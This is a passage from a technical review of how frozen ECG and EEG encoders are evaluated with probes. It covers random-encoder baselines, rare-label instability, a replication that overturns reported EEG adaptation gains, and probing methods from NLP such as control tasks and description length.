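| PTB-XL FORM | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| PTB-XL RHYTHM | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.959 | 0.903 | 0.968 |
| CPSC2018 | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.849 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.958 |
| EchoNext | 0.773 | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

The random encoder clearly beats CLOCS and HeartLang on SUPER, FORM and EchoNext. On EchoNext it also matches D-BETA and KED, although both are far ahead of it on the other datasets. It comes last on RHYTHM.

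CLOCS may be at a disadvantage here. Berger and colleagues had to retrain it and extend it from one ECG lead to twelve. It also processes each ten-second recording as two five-second halves, and they average the predicted probabilities. The result applies to this version of CLOCS, and its original developers might have got better results with it.

The individual labels show what a random network preserves. These are AUROCs on PTB-XL:

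| Label | Test positives | Random | HeartLang | KED | MERL | D-BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 214 | 0.917 | 0.823 | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.862 |
| Low QRS voltage | 18 | 0.937 | 0.771 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.809 |
| Atrioventricular block | 82 | 0.743 | 0.852 | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.976 |
| Prolonged PR interval | 34 | 0.610 | 0.773 | 0.934 | 0.958 | 0.964 |

The first two labels depend largely on wave height and the last two on the timing between waves. A random convolution responds more strongly to a taller wave, so the probe can recover height from its output. Timing is harder to recover, probably because the network averages its responses over the whole recording. Berger and colleagues suggest more generally that the signal for many tasks is so apparent that random convolutions do not distort it.

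Pretraining can also destroy information about the height of the ECG waveform. Lewis and colleagues left their inputs unscaled because rescaling each recording by its own statistics removes the absolute voltages that doctors use to diagnose hypertrophy. An encoder that rescales its inputs could therefore score below a random one on hypertrophy labels, however well it was trained.

Because a single random network might have scored well by chance, Berger and colleagues evaluated a grid of random encoders with different architectures and preprocessing. They concluded that random encoders are "surprisingly strong baselines". Lewis and colleagues independently tested a random transformer, which scored 87.0% on SUPER, close to the ResNet's 86.1%.

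A random encoder is a more informative baseline than an AUROC of 0.5, because it shows how much a probe can achieve with the architecture and the labels alone. If a pretrained encoder does no better, its score is not evidence that pretraining helped on that task. The pretrained encoder may still do much better on other labels or with less training data, so a tie does not show that it learned nothing. On RHYTHM, Lewis and colleagues found that the pretrained encoder MELP scored 9.7 points higher than the random one with all the labels and 19.5 points higher with 1% of them.

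### Three positives and first place

Thirteen of the 59 PTB-XL labels have fewer than ten test positives, yet each counts as much in the macro-average as a label with hundreds. FORM has four such labels, and removing them causes the reversal between MERL and KED described in the first section. MERL drops from first place to third, behind KED and D-BETA. The four labels have 13 test positives between them:

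| Label removed | Test positives | MERL | KED | Effect on MERL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST elevation | 3 | 0.921 | 0.585 | +0.018 |
| T-wave abnormality | 3 | 0.868 | 0.741 | +0.007 |
| High QRS voltage | 6 | 0.936 | 0.943 | −0.000 |
| Premature complexes | 1 | 0.761 | 0.967 | −0.011 |

The last column is the difference in AUROC divided by 19, the number of labels. Three recordings with ST elevation contribute 0.018 to MERL's lead, about twelve times the lead itself. KED's interval for that label runs from 0.295 to 0.936, so these three recordings give almost no information about which encoder detects ST elevation better.

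Removing the rare labels changed the encoder ranking less on the other groups. On SUB, D-BETA overtook MERL for second place and the random encoder overtook HeartLang. On RHYTHM, the random encoder overtook CLOCS. The top encoder stayed the same on both.

The random encoder's score shows how unstable these results can be. In the early version of the study, removing the four FORM labels raised it by 0.076. Berger and colleagues later found that some of their dataset downloads were incomplete, so they repaired the data and reran the experiments with new random seeds. In the corrected results, removing the labels lowered the score by 0.002.

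**A single positive gives a misleadingly narrow interval.** KED's AUROC for premature complexes has an interval of only 0.956 to 0.977, although the test set contains just one positive recording. Each resample either includes that recording with the same score or omits it, which leaves AUROC undefined. The interval therefore reflects only the variation among the roughly 900 negatives and doesn't measure how well KED would rank another patient with the same condition.

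The same problem affects CSN. For five of its labels, the intervals are exactly as narrow as a single test positive would produce. For one of these, fragmented QRS complexes, HeartLang has an AUROC of 0.025 and D-BETA 0.985. The five positive recordings alone add 0.043 to D-BETA's lead over MERL in macro-AUROC across all 48 labels. Bootstrapping can't fix this, so Berger and colleagues recommend excluding labels with too few test positives. The cut-off of ten is a convention, and labels that barely meet it are still noisy. For an enlarged right atrium, which has exactly ten positives, the random encoder's interval is 0.738 to 0.964.

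### When AUROC is close to its maximum

For complete left bundle branch block, the conduction fault from the first section, every encoder has an AUROC of at least 0.97, but AUPRC ranges from 0.68 for CLOCS to 0.97 for D-BETA. Only 54 of about 2,100 test recordings are positive, so if 1% of the negatives rank above a patient with the block, AUROC barely falls, but about 21 false alarms come before that patient. Even AUPRC does not separate MERL (0.947) from KED (0.949), because their intervals are about 0.08 to 0.10 wide.

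### Reporting choices and probe settings

These changes in ranking all come from how the study reports its results. Each label has its own probe, so removing a label from the average leaves the other probes unchanged. AUROC and AUPRC are computed from the same predictions, and adding a random encoder to the table does not affect the other encoders' scores. Berger and colleagues ran only one sweep, so we cannot tell from their results whether probe settings would also change the order.

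Comparing their scores with those of Lewis and colleagues gives a hint. Lewis and colleagues used the standard probe settings of earlier ECG papers and the published encoder weights. These are macro-AUROCs with all the labels, in percent:

| Labels and encoder | Berger and colleagues | Lewis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SUPER, MERL | 90.1 | 89.9 |
| SUPER, D-BETA | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| RHYTHM, MERL | 90.3 | 90.1 |
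| RHYTHM, D-BETA | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| FORM, MERL | 85.3 | 80.7 |
| FORM, D-BETA | 84.5 | 85.0 |

Five of the six scores agree to within about half a point, but MERL's score on FORM is 4.6 points lower in the second study and falls behind D-BETA's. The probe settings may be responsible, but FORM also contains the four unstable labels, and the studies may have prepared the recordings differently. Fitting both probes to the same stored embeddings would show whether the probe settings caused the drop.

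### Other benchmarks and baselines

The random encoder also does well in Lewis and colleagues' study, so its strength does not seem to depend on the sweep. On structural heart disease it scored 76.1%, against 76.6% for D-BETA and 78.3% for MERL. But the study's own encoder, which learned from several kinds of clinical notes, reached 83.4%. Across all 98 labels in the main comparison, the random encoder averaged 83.6% and the pretrained ones 88.8% to 93.6%. So pretraining can help considerably, even on tasks where some earlier encoders barely beat random weights.

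Al-Masud, Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, found that encoders rank similarly whether fine-tuned or frozen, with some exceptions. The encoder ST-MEM ranked among the best with a linear classifier but not with a non-linear one, and ECG-CPC consistently did worse with a linear classifier. These results are more direct evidence than anything in the position paper that the choice of probe can change a ranking.

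Few papers report enough to judge such differences. Berger and colleagues surveyed 28 papers that introduced ECG encoders, drawn from major machine-learning conferences and from the citations in those conference papers. Twelve (43%) gave no measure of uncertainty for their main results, ten reported no scores for individual labels, and 17 did not compare with a random encoder. Only two papers reported uncertainty, scores for individual labels and a comparison with a random encoder. The survey favours work that the machine-learning community reads, so the figures may not hold for cardiology journals.

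A measure of uncertainty can also omit the main source of noise, which is variation between patients. Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *BenchECG and xECG*, trained each probe with five random seeds and reported the standard deviation of the scores. On a fixed test set, this captures variation from training but not between patients. A converged logistic regression with an L2 penalty gives the same result for every seed, so its standard deviation would be zero even for a label with only one positive case in the test set.

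Other baselines are harder to beat than random weights. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026) compares frozen encoders with a network trained from scratch on each task's labels. On CPSC2018, this network reached a macro-AUROC of 0.962, between the pretrained encoders ECGFounder (0.966) and CPC (0.961). Cava Lab's *Benchmarking mortality risk prediction from electrocardiograms* (2025) found that models using only demographic data can be surprisingly competitive at predicting deaths. An encoder that beats random weights at forecasting heart failure may therefore still add little to what a doctor could predict from the patient's age and sex.

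## A reported gain in EEG seizure detection that vanished with matched probes

The ECG studies deliberately used a random encoder as a baseline. A 2026 comparison of EEG encoders may have used one by accident and so produced a large gain that it credited to self-supervised training. A replication corrected that fault and found smaller gains, most of which disappeared once the probes had enough training.

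### The reported gain

Dani and Liebe (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for EEG-FM under Fixed Computational Budgets*, asked whether a hospital could use its own unlabelled recordings to improve a pretrained EEG encoder with little compute. They used two encoders: BIOT, pretrained by contrastive learning, and CBraMod, pretrained to fill in masked parts of the signal. They briefly continued each encoder's original pretraining task on unlabelled EEG from the new dataset, updating only the last block. They then froze the whole encoder and trained a linear probe for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0004.

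The largest gains were on CHB-MIT, a set of recordings from children with epilepsy, where the task is to detect seizures in ten-second windows. AUROC is in percent, so random guessing gives 50.

| Encoder | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 46.93 | 83.08 | 36.2 |
| CBraMod | 54.14 | 83.67 | 29.5 |

BIOT's AUPRC rose from 1.53%, which is about the share of test windows that are positive, to 31.52%. Dani and Liebe concluded that the pretrained features contained no usable signal for such rare events until adaptation aligned them with the new data.

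### Random weights and the wrong layer

Joseph Sankoorikal Johny and Antony J. Sankoorikal tried to reproduce these gains in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*. They ran Dani and Liebe's released code and wrote their own version, which agreed with the original to within 0.00001 on identical inputs.

In the released code, the adaptation step loads the pretrained weights only if the user fills in a setting that every supplied configuration file leaves empty. By default, the code adapts an encoder with random weights and then probes it. The baseline probe uses the pretrained weights, so a default run compares a pretrained encoder with an almost random one.

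On this test set, BIOT with random weights does far better than pretrained BIOT. Johny and Sankoorikal measured an AUROC of 55.0 for pretrained BIOT, 90.1 for random BIOT, and 90.2 for random BIOT after adaptation, so adaptation added about 0.1 points. The test set has only two patients, on whom pretrained BIOT scored 41.2 and 64.0 and random BIOT scored 97.0 and 86.1. When Johny and Sankoorikal rotated through five groups of test patients, starting from random weights was only 0.2 points better than starting from pretrained ones, with a 95% interval extending about 17 points either side.

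The second fault affects CBraMod. Its pretraining network ends in a layer that turns each embedding back into a stretch of EEG. CBraMod's official code removes this layer before probing, but the released code keeps it, so the probe receives the reconstructed signal. The layer almost erases the directions that hold about two-thirds of the embedding's variance. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's values to zero during training, also stayed on, so the same window produced a different output each time. These random changes were larger than the differences between windows.

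Johny and Sankoorikal tested all four combinations of layer and dropout, always starting from the pretrained weights:

| Probe reads | Dropout | Frozen CBraMod | Adapted CBraMod | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | On | 65.36 | 74.04 | +8.67 |
| Reconstruction | Off | 83.29 | 85.35 | +2.06 |
| Embedding | On | 87.12 | 87.53 | +0.40 |
| Embedding | Off | 92.00 | 92.02 | +0.01 |

Adaptation also retrains the reconstruction layer, which may explain why it helps most in the top row. In the bottom row, CBraMod without adaptation scores 8 points above the score Dani and Liebe reported with adaptation.

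When the pretrained weights are loaded and the probe receives the embedding without dropout, the gain is −0.6 points for BIOT (95% interval −3.8 to +2.6) and +0.01 for CBraMod (−0.02 to +0.04). These intervals reflect only the variation between five random seeds on the same two patients.

It is not known whether the published numbers came from the default settings. A random start gives BIOT a gain of 36.0 points, close to the published 36.2, but the two scores used to calculate that gain are each about 5 points higher than the published ones. No configuration reproduced all the published CHB-MIT results. Johny and Sankoorikal wrote to Dani and Liebe in September and October 2026 and had received no reply by 16 November.

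### Identical features, different probes

Johny and Sankoorikal also changed the test data. The preprocessing that Dani and Liebe inherited from BIOT, which at least 14 papers use, labels a window positive only if a seizure starts or ends inside it. Windows in the middle of a long seizure are therefore labelled seizure-free, which happened to 70 of the 114 regular test windows that contained seizure activity. The same script adds overlapping extra windows around each seizure, and these make up 206 of the 252 test positives. The revised protocol labels any window that overlaps a seizure as positive, drops the extra windows from validation and testing, and rotates through five groups of test patients. It also adds a second dataset, Siena, with 14 patients and 47 seizures, in unfiltered and filtered versions.

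With the original 10-epoch recipe, CBraMod gained at most 0.3 points from adaptation in any of these settings, but BIOT gained 9.2 points on Siena. Johny and Sankoorikal then kept the embeddings fixed and tuned the probes. They first tried 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for up to 200 epochs, then 30 combinations for up to 500. In both searches, they chose the setting and the stopping epoch by validation AUROC, and they searched as extensively for the frozen encoder as for the adapted one. The table shows BIOT's gain from adaptation on raw features. The last row uses the input scaling from BIOT's pretraining, which the released code had replaced.

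| Data | Fixed recipe | 16 settings | 30 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, five rotations | +1.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Siena, five rotations | +9.2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| Filtered Siena, five rotations | +4.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| CHB-MIT, original split, BIOT's own scaling | +8.8 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

The gains shrank because the fixed recipe had stopped too early. On Siena, tuning raised frozen BIOT from 51.3 to 73.6 and the adapted encoder from 60.6 to about 75. The increase for frozen BIOT was more than twice what adaptation had appeared to add. In a separate check of the fixed recipe, 58 of 90 probes on raw BIOT features had their best validation score in the last epoch, which suggests they were still improving. The recipe therefore partly measured how quickly a probe could learn from each set of features.

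Standardising the features removed most of the problem, even with 10 epochs of training. It raised frozen BIOT's score on Siena to 68.6 and reduced the gain from adaptation to 1.7 points. The gain was 1.9 points on filtered Siena and 0.1 on CHB-MIT. For CBraMod, the gain stayed between −0.3 and +0.4 points.

Much of the random encoder's lead on the two original test patients also comes from the probe. Random BIOT features have a standard deviation 3.5 to 11 times that of pretrained ones, so the probe learned faster from them with the recipe's AdamW optimiser.

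| Probe on the original split | Pretrained BIOT | Random BIOT | Random encoder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe, raw features | 55.0 | 90.1 | 35.1 |
| Fixed recipe, standardised features | 79.1 | 88.4 | 9.3 |
| Logistic regression, standardised, tuned $C$ | 84.0 | 89.1 | 5.1 |

About 30 of the 35 points disappear with a better probe. The two encoders stay in the same order on this split, but across the settings Johny and Sankoorikal tested, tuning reversed the order in 7 of 16 comparisons between pretrained and random BIOT, mostly where the original difference was about 2 points or less.

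They also tried stronger adaptation on Siena, with a learning rate about 33 times as high. Two versions gained 21.1 and 21.5 points under the fixed probe recipe, but only 2.4 and 3.1 with tuned probes. However, the fixed-recipe results came from one seed per rotation and the tuned-probe results from three.

### Adapting on noise

If adaptation helps because the encoder learns about the new hospital's EEG, adapting on meaningless data should not help. Johny and Sankoorikal tested this by training BIOT's last block on random noise that matched the mean and standard deviation of the real recordings in each channel. They kept everything else the same, including the number of updates.

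Under the fixed recipe on Siena, BIOT scored 51.3 without adaptation, 59.0 after adapting on noise and 60.6 after adapting on EEG. Adapting on noise therefore produced about 7.6 of the 9.2 points gained by adapting on EEG. A small change to the last block, whether from noise or EEG, apparently made the features easier for an undertrained probe to use. With the 30-setting search on raw features, EEG adaptation beat noise adaptation by 0.1 points.

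Under the fixed recipe, adapting on real EEG clearly beat adapting on noise in only two of the 20 main comparisons, both on the original split with BIOT's own scaling. In one of them, the encoder scored 33.1 without adaptation, 33.3 after noise and 41.9 after EEG, all worse than guessing. With the 30-setting search, all three encoders scored above 72, and EEG scored 0.6 lower than noise. The other comparison used a different probe head, which Johny and Sankoorikal did not tune.

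The noise control also weakens Dani and Liebe's conclusion that, for a fixed number of recording windows, performance does not depend on how many patients the windows come from. The replication produced the same flat curve for BIOT on Siena with the fixed recipe and raw features, about 12.7 points above the frozen encoder. But the curve for noise adaptation was just as flat, even though the noise does not come from patients. Standardising the features reduced the gain over the frozen encoder to about 2.9 points.

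One result does favour real EEG. In experiments with more adaptation steps, EEG adaptation on unfiltered Siena beat noise by 0.35 to 0.50 points of average precision, a version of AUPRC. The intervals exclude zero even after the correction described below. But the advantage is small and appeared only with raw features and the fixed recipe, and nobody has repeated the comparison with tuned probes.

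### Grid edges and converged probes

The tuned probes may not be the best possible either. In the larger search, 864 of the 1,010 selected fits were at an edge of the grid, compared with 944 in the smaller search. With six learning rates and five weight decays, 18 of the 30 settings are at an edge, so even a random choice would land on one 60% of the time. One edge is a weight decay of zero, which cannot go lower. A more serious problem is that 428 fits used the highest learning rate, 0.01. Widening the search had already moved BIOT's gain on Siena from 0.2 to 1.7 points, and widening it again could move it further.

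Johny and Sankoorikal therefore fitted L2-regularised logistic regressions to the same BIOT features in two settings, Siena and the original split with BIOT's own scaling. They chose $C$ on validation data. All 840 fits converged, and refitting the selected models with a tolerance a thousand times stricter changed validation AUROC by less than 0.1 points.

None of the eight comparisons of EEG adaptation with either no adaptation or noise showed an improvement. On the original split with raw features, adaptation gained 0.2 points (95% interval −1.3 to +1.7), so insufficient training cannot explain the lack of a gain there. The Siena estimates were much less precise because there are so few patients. One interval extended to +10.8, so a moderate gain on Siena is still possible.

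### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

The Siena intervals are wide partly because of a correction for overlapping training data. Each rotation tests on different patients, but any two rotations share many of their training patients. The five measured gains are therefore not independent. Treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

Suppose the gains from $k$ rotations have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$. The ordinary 95% interval is

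$$\bar d \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac1k},$$

where $t$ is 2.78 for five rotations. The correction, named after Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, adds the ratio of test to training examples:

$$\bar d \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac1k+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}.$$

The extra term accounts for the correlation $\rho$ between any two of the gains. This correlation makes their mean more variable, and it also makes the gains more alike, so $s$ understates how much each one varies. Correcting for both effects replaces $1/k$ with $1/k+\rho/(1-\rho)$. Five results are too few to estimate $\rho$, so the correction assumes that $\rho$ is the test set's share of the combined training and test data, which makes $\rho/(1-\rho)$ equal to $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$. This assumption is a rule of thumb, and the true correlation could be higher or lower.

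For BIOT on Siena under the fixed recipe, the mean gain is 9.2, the standard deviation is about 5.6 and the size ratio is 0.347. The ordinary interval, 9.2 ± 7.0, excludes zero, but the corrected interval is 1.65 times as wide, 9.2 ± 11.5, and includes zero. So even before any tuning, the evidence for BIOT's largest gain under the revised protocol was weaker than it looked. The upper limit of the corrected interval is 20.7, far below the 36.2 points that Dani and Liebe reported on CHB-MIT.

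More rotations would reduce $1/k$ but leave the second term unchanged, because splitting the same 14 patients again adds no new patients. The correction does not apply to the original split, where the five runs differ only in their random seeds.

### Equivalence testing

An interval that includes zero does not show that adaptation has no effect. The interval may simply be wide. Equivalence testing asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter, which requires choosing a margin first. Johny and Sankoorikal chose 3 AUROC points in either direction and ran two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gain of 3 points or more and the other against a loss of 3 or more. If both reject, the frozen and adapted encoders count as equivalent. This amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test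 uses 5% in one tail.)

In the corrected results on the original split, CBraMod's gain of 0.01 passes easily. BIOT's gain of −0.6 just fails because its 90% interval runs from about −3.1 to +1.9, even though the estimate is close to zero and far from significant. With tuned probes on the same features, the estimate is +0.9 and the interval runs from about −1.1 to +2.9, which just passes.

### Six unresolved comparisons

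The 30-setting search produced 18 comparisons between adapted and frozen encoders, covering both encoders, raw and standardised features, and several datasets. The gains ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. Twelve comparisons passed the equivalence test, with the Nadeau–Bengio correction wherever it applied. The other six showed neither equivalence nor a gain:

| Encoder and data | Features | Gain | 95% interval |
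|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT, original split | Standardised | −0.5 | −8.9 to +7.9 |
| BIOT, original split, its own scaling | Standardised | +5.7 | −1.0 to +12.3 |
| CBraMod, CHB-MIT rotations | Raw | +0.3 | −11.1 to +11.8 |
| BIOT, Siena | Raw | +1.7 | −1.0 to +4.4 |
| BIOT, Siena | Standardised | +1.7 | −0.7 to +4.1 |
| BIOT, filtered Siena | Standardised | +1.3 | −6.0 to +8.7 |

The 5.7-point gain in the second row probably comes more from the search than from the features, because the gain was only about 0.6 points with converged logistic regressions on the same features, which passed the equivalence test. The two Siena rows are harder to dismiss because their uncorrected intervals exclude zero, and a gain of 1 or 2 points would fit the data well.

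The count of 12 depends on the margin, which has no clinical basis. Six comparisons pass with a margin of 2 points, and only two pass with a margin of 1 point. The 18 comparisons also reuse the same encoders and patients, so they are not independent. Johny and Sankoorikal designed the tuned searches after seeing the fixed-recipe results, although they settled each protocol before running it.

Some of the original claims remain untested. Dani and Liebe also reported gains on two datasets from Temple University Hospital, including 14.7 AUROC points for CBraMod at detecting abnormal recordings. The released code has the same faults for these datasets, but Johny and Sankoorikal could not retest the gains because they did not have the data. They also did not tune probes for BIOT after adapting the whole encoder. Under the fixed recipe, adapting the whole encoder scored 9.8 points higher on the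 CHB-MIT rotations than adapting only the last block (corrected interval −3.0 to +22.6).

### Other EEG comparisons

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a separate study with similar controls, also found that most of the gains developers had reported for their pretrained encoders shrank or vanished. It compared the encoders with randomly initialised copies and with simple measures of signal strength in different frequency bands, and used validation data to choose which layer to probe.

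Simple features were also a strong baseline in the replication. Johny and Sankoorikal computed 112 features, such as the power in five frequency bands for each channel, and fitted a logistic regression that scored 83.4 on Siena. That was about 10 points above frozen BIOT, even when BIOT's probe was tuned. Pretraining looks more useful for CBraMod, which scored 89.5 on filtered Siena against 84.0 for the simple features and beat them in all five rotations.

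The benchmark *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?* describes linear probing of such encoders as "consistently weak". But frozen BIOT scored either 51.3 or 73.6 on Siena depending only on the probe, which is a reason to check how the probes were trained before blaming the encoders.

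## What a probe score measures

BIOT's embeddings contained the same information whether the probe scored 51.3 or 73.6, so the two scores can't both measure that information. Researchers use probe scores to support three claims: that the embedding contains information about the label, that a linear classifier can extract it, or that a classifier can extract it easily, with few labels or little tuning. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of probing in language research, found that papers often use words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" for these claims without defining them.

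### Information, linear access and ease

Suppose an encoder outputs two features, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The label is positive when the two features are equal. The features determine the label, yet the best logistic regression predicts a 50% probability of a positive label for every point.

A second encoder outputs the same two features and their product. The product adds no information, because the two features determine it, but a linear probe can now classify every point correctly. A third encoder adds 500 noise features to these three. With unlimited labels, a linear probe on it would still classify every point correctly, but with 200 labels it could overfit the noise.

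The three encoders contain the same information about the label. Only a linear probe separates the first from the second, and only a shortage of labels separates the second from the third. The right probe therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Classifier | Labels and settings |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The most accurate one available | As many labels as possible, everything tuned |
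| A linear classifier can extract it | Linear | Many labels, standardised features, tuned $C$, run to convergence |
| Extraction is easy | Linear, or whatever the user will fit | Few labels, counting those used for validation, or a fixed recipe |

BIOT scored 51.3 with a fixed probe recipe on raw features. This score comes closest to measuring how easily a linear probe can use the features, but much of it reflected the features' scale.

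### Why an encoder cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the first claim literally. Let $H(y)$ be the average log loss from always predicting the base rates, and $H(y\mid x)$ the loss of the best possible classifier that sees the embedding $x$. The difference is the *mutual information* between label and embedding. No real probe can have a lower expected loss than the best possible classifier, so

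$$I(y;x)=H(y)-H(y\mid x)\;\ge\;H(y)-\text{expected log loss of the probe}.$$

For the conduction fault in the ECG study, $H(y)$ is about 0.12. A probe with a loss of 0.03 on new recordings would give a lower bound of 0.09 on the information, and one with a loss of 0.02 would raise that bound to 0.10. The most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is, so on this view the usual preference for simple probes is a mistake.

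Mutual information can't rank encoders that give every input a different embedding. Processing data can lose information about a label but never add any, and these encoders lose none, so their embeddings are all exactly as informative about the label as the raw input. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, a language model that embeds each word according to its sentence. The same argument applies to an ECG encoder, even one with random weights, provided that no two recordings get identical embeddings.

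Their experiments support this. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence, on identifying parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in eleven languages. For each language and representation, they trained 50 neural-network probes with random settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either representation, 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Finnish, it was 0.25 bits with BERT and 0.19 with fastText. BERT did no better than fastText in six of the eleven languages.

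In theory, BERT can't score worse than a representation that only identifies the word, because BERT's embedding also identifies it. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the cases where BERT did score worse to finite training data. So even a powerful, well-tuned probe partly measured how easily it could learn from each representation. They accept this and suggest that future work properly define ease of extraction, which they did not attempt.

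### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity and enough labels could learn a task almost regardless of how the encoder arranges its information. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by giving each distinct word a random but fixed part of speech, so that "dog" might be a preposition wherever it occurs. A probe can learn this *control task* only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

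The probes were tested on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, with about 40,000 training sentences and 45 parts of speech. Accuracies are in percent.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
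| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task. This difference could easily come from its greater ability to memorise, since the linear probe memorises a great deal but the network memorises far better.

Regularisation changed selectivity much more than accuracy, but not every method raised selectivity. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, and early stopping did little to make the networks more selective on this task. Shrinking the hidden layer or training on fewer sentences did help. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an L2 penalty raised the one-hidden-layer network's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. The penalty that maximises validation accuracy may therefore not be the one that makes a probe selective.

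Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can recognise individual words more easily from the first layer, because it is closer to the input, and use them as a shortcut. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, nearly as high as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Judged by accuracy alone, training would seem to have added almost nothing to the second layer.

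Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, a real part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, and they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at imitating one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.5% on a control task, which suggested that it was unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode the answers to a random task. An embedding that identifies the word contains the information needed for the control task.

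These objections are stronger against choosing a probe by selectivity alone than against reporting selectivity, since a reader who knows that a probe reaches 93% on random labels will be more careful with its 97% on real ones. The two camps also disagree less than they appear to. Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own control, which compares the embedding with a stripped-down version of itself, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found in theory and in experiments that the two controls are equivalent as long as they are randomised. Selectivity is still in use, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes of language models.

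The method does not carry over directly to ECGs or photographs. It works on text because words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random label in training and reuse it on the test set. If every recording is unique and gets its own random label, all probes score at chance on the test set and selectivity cannot measure memorisation. The control labels have to depend on something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes take a language model's internal activations at some point in a chain of reasoning and predict whether inserting them into another run (a "patch") will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position.

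One of its controls gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one language model and 0.263 for another, so their scores reflect more than position. Each control probe uses the L2 penalty chosen for the matching real probe, which holds regularisation constant, although the first control might do better with a penalty tuned for it. A similar test for medical encoders would give all samples from the same hospital or recording machine the same random label.

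### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring ease of extraction as the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has only the embeddings. A good probe shortens the message, because labels that it predicts confidently and correctly take almost no bits to send. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the message length must also account for the probe.

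In the *online code*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of $t_1$ labels costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, retrain on the larger set, and continue. The total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{block } i+1),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks assigns to the correct labels of the next one.

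An online code could split 1,000 yes-or-no labels into blocks of 100, 400 and 500, and encode each block after the first with a probe trained on the earlier blocks. The first block takes 100 bits, one per label. If the probe on encoder A uses 0.5 bits per label after 100 examples and 0.3 after 500, its code is 100 + 200 + 150 = 450 bits long. If the probe on encoder B uses 0.8 bits per label after 100 examples and also 0.3 after 500, its code is 570 bits long. Both probes have the same final loss, but B's code is longer because its probe has a higher loss after 100 examples.

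The *variational code* pays for the probe's weights directly. An L2-regularised probe already does something similar. Dividing its objective by $C$ gives

$$\sum_i \ell_i+\frac{1}{2C}\lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

in which the first term is the cost of the labels given the probe. The second is the cost of describing the weights under a normal distribution with variance $C$, leaving out terms that depend only on $C$, the number of weights and the precision.

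Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a network of two hidden layers. The codes here are online codes, in thousands of bits.

| Representation | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code, real | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels needed a much longer code. Accuracy was no higher on the real labels for eight of the ten network sizes tested, while description length was shorter for the real labels at all ten. The ranking of the first and second layers also changed with the random seed when measured by accuracy, but not when measured by description length.

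The measure also separates trained from random encoders more clearly than accuracy does. In a second experiment on parts of speech, ELMo's first layer had an accuracy of 97.8% and a version with random weights 95.7%, but the random version's code was 53% longer. The variational and online codes mostly agreed across seven tasks. One exception was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code was slightly shorter for the random version of the second layer, while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained version.

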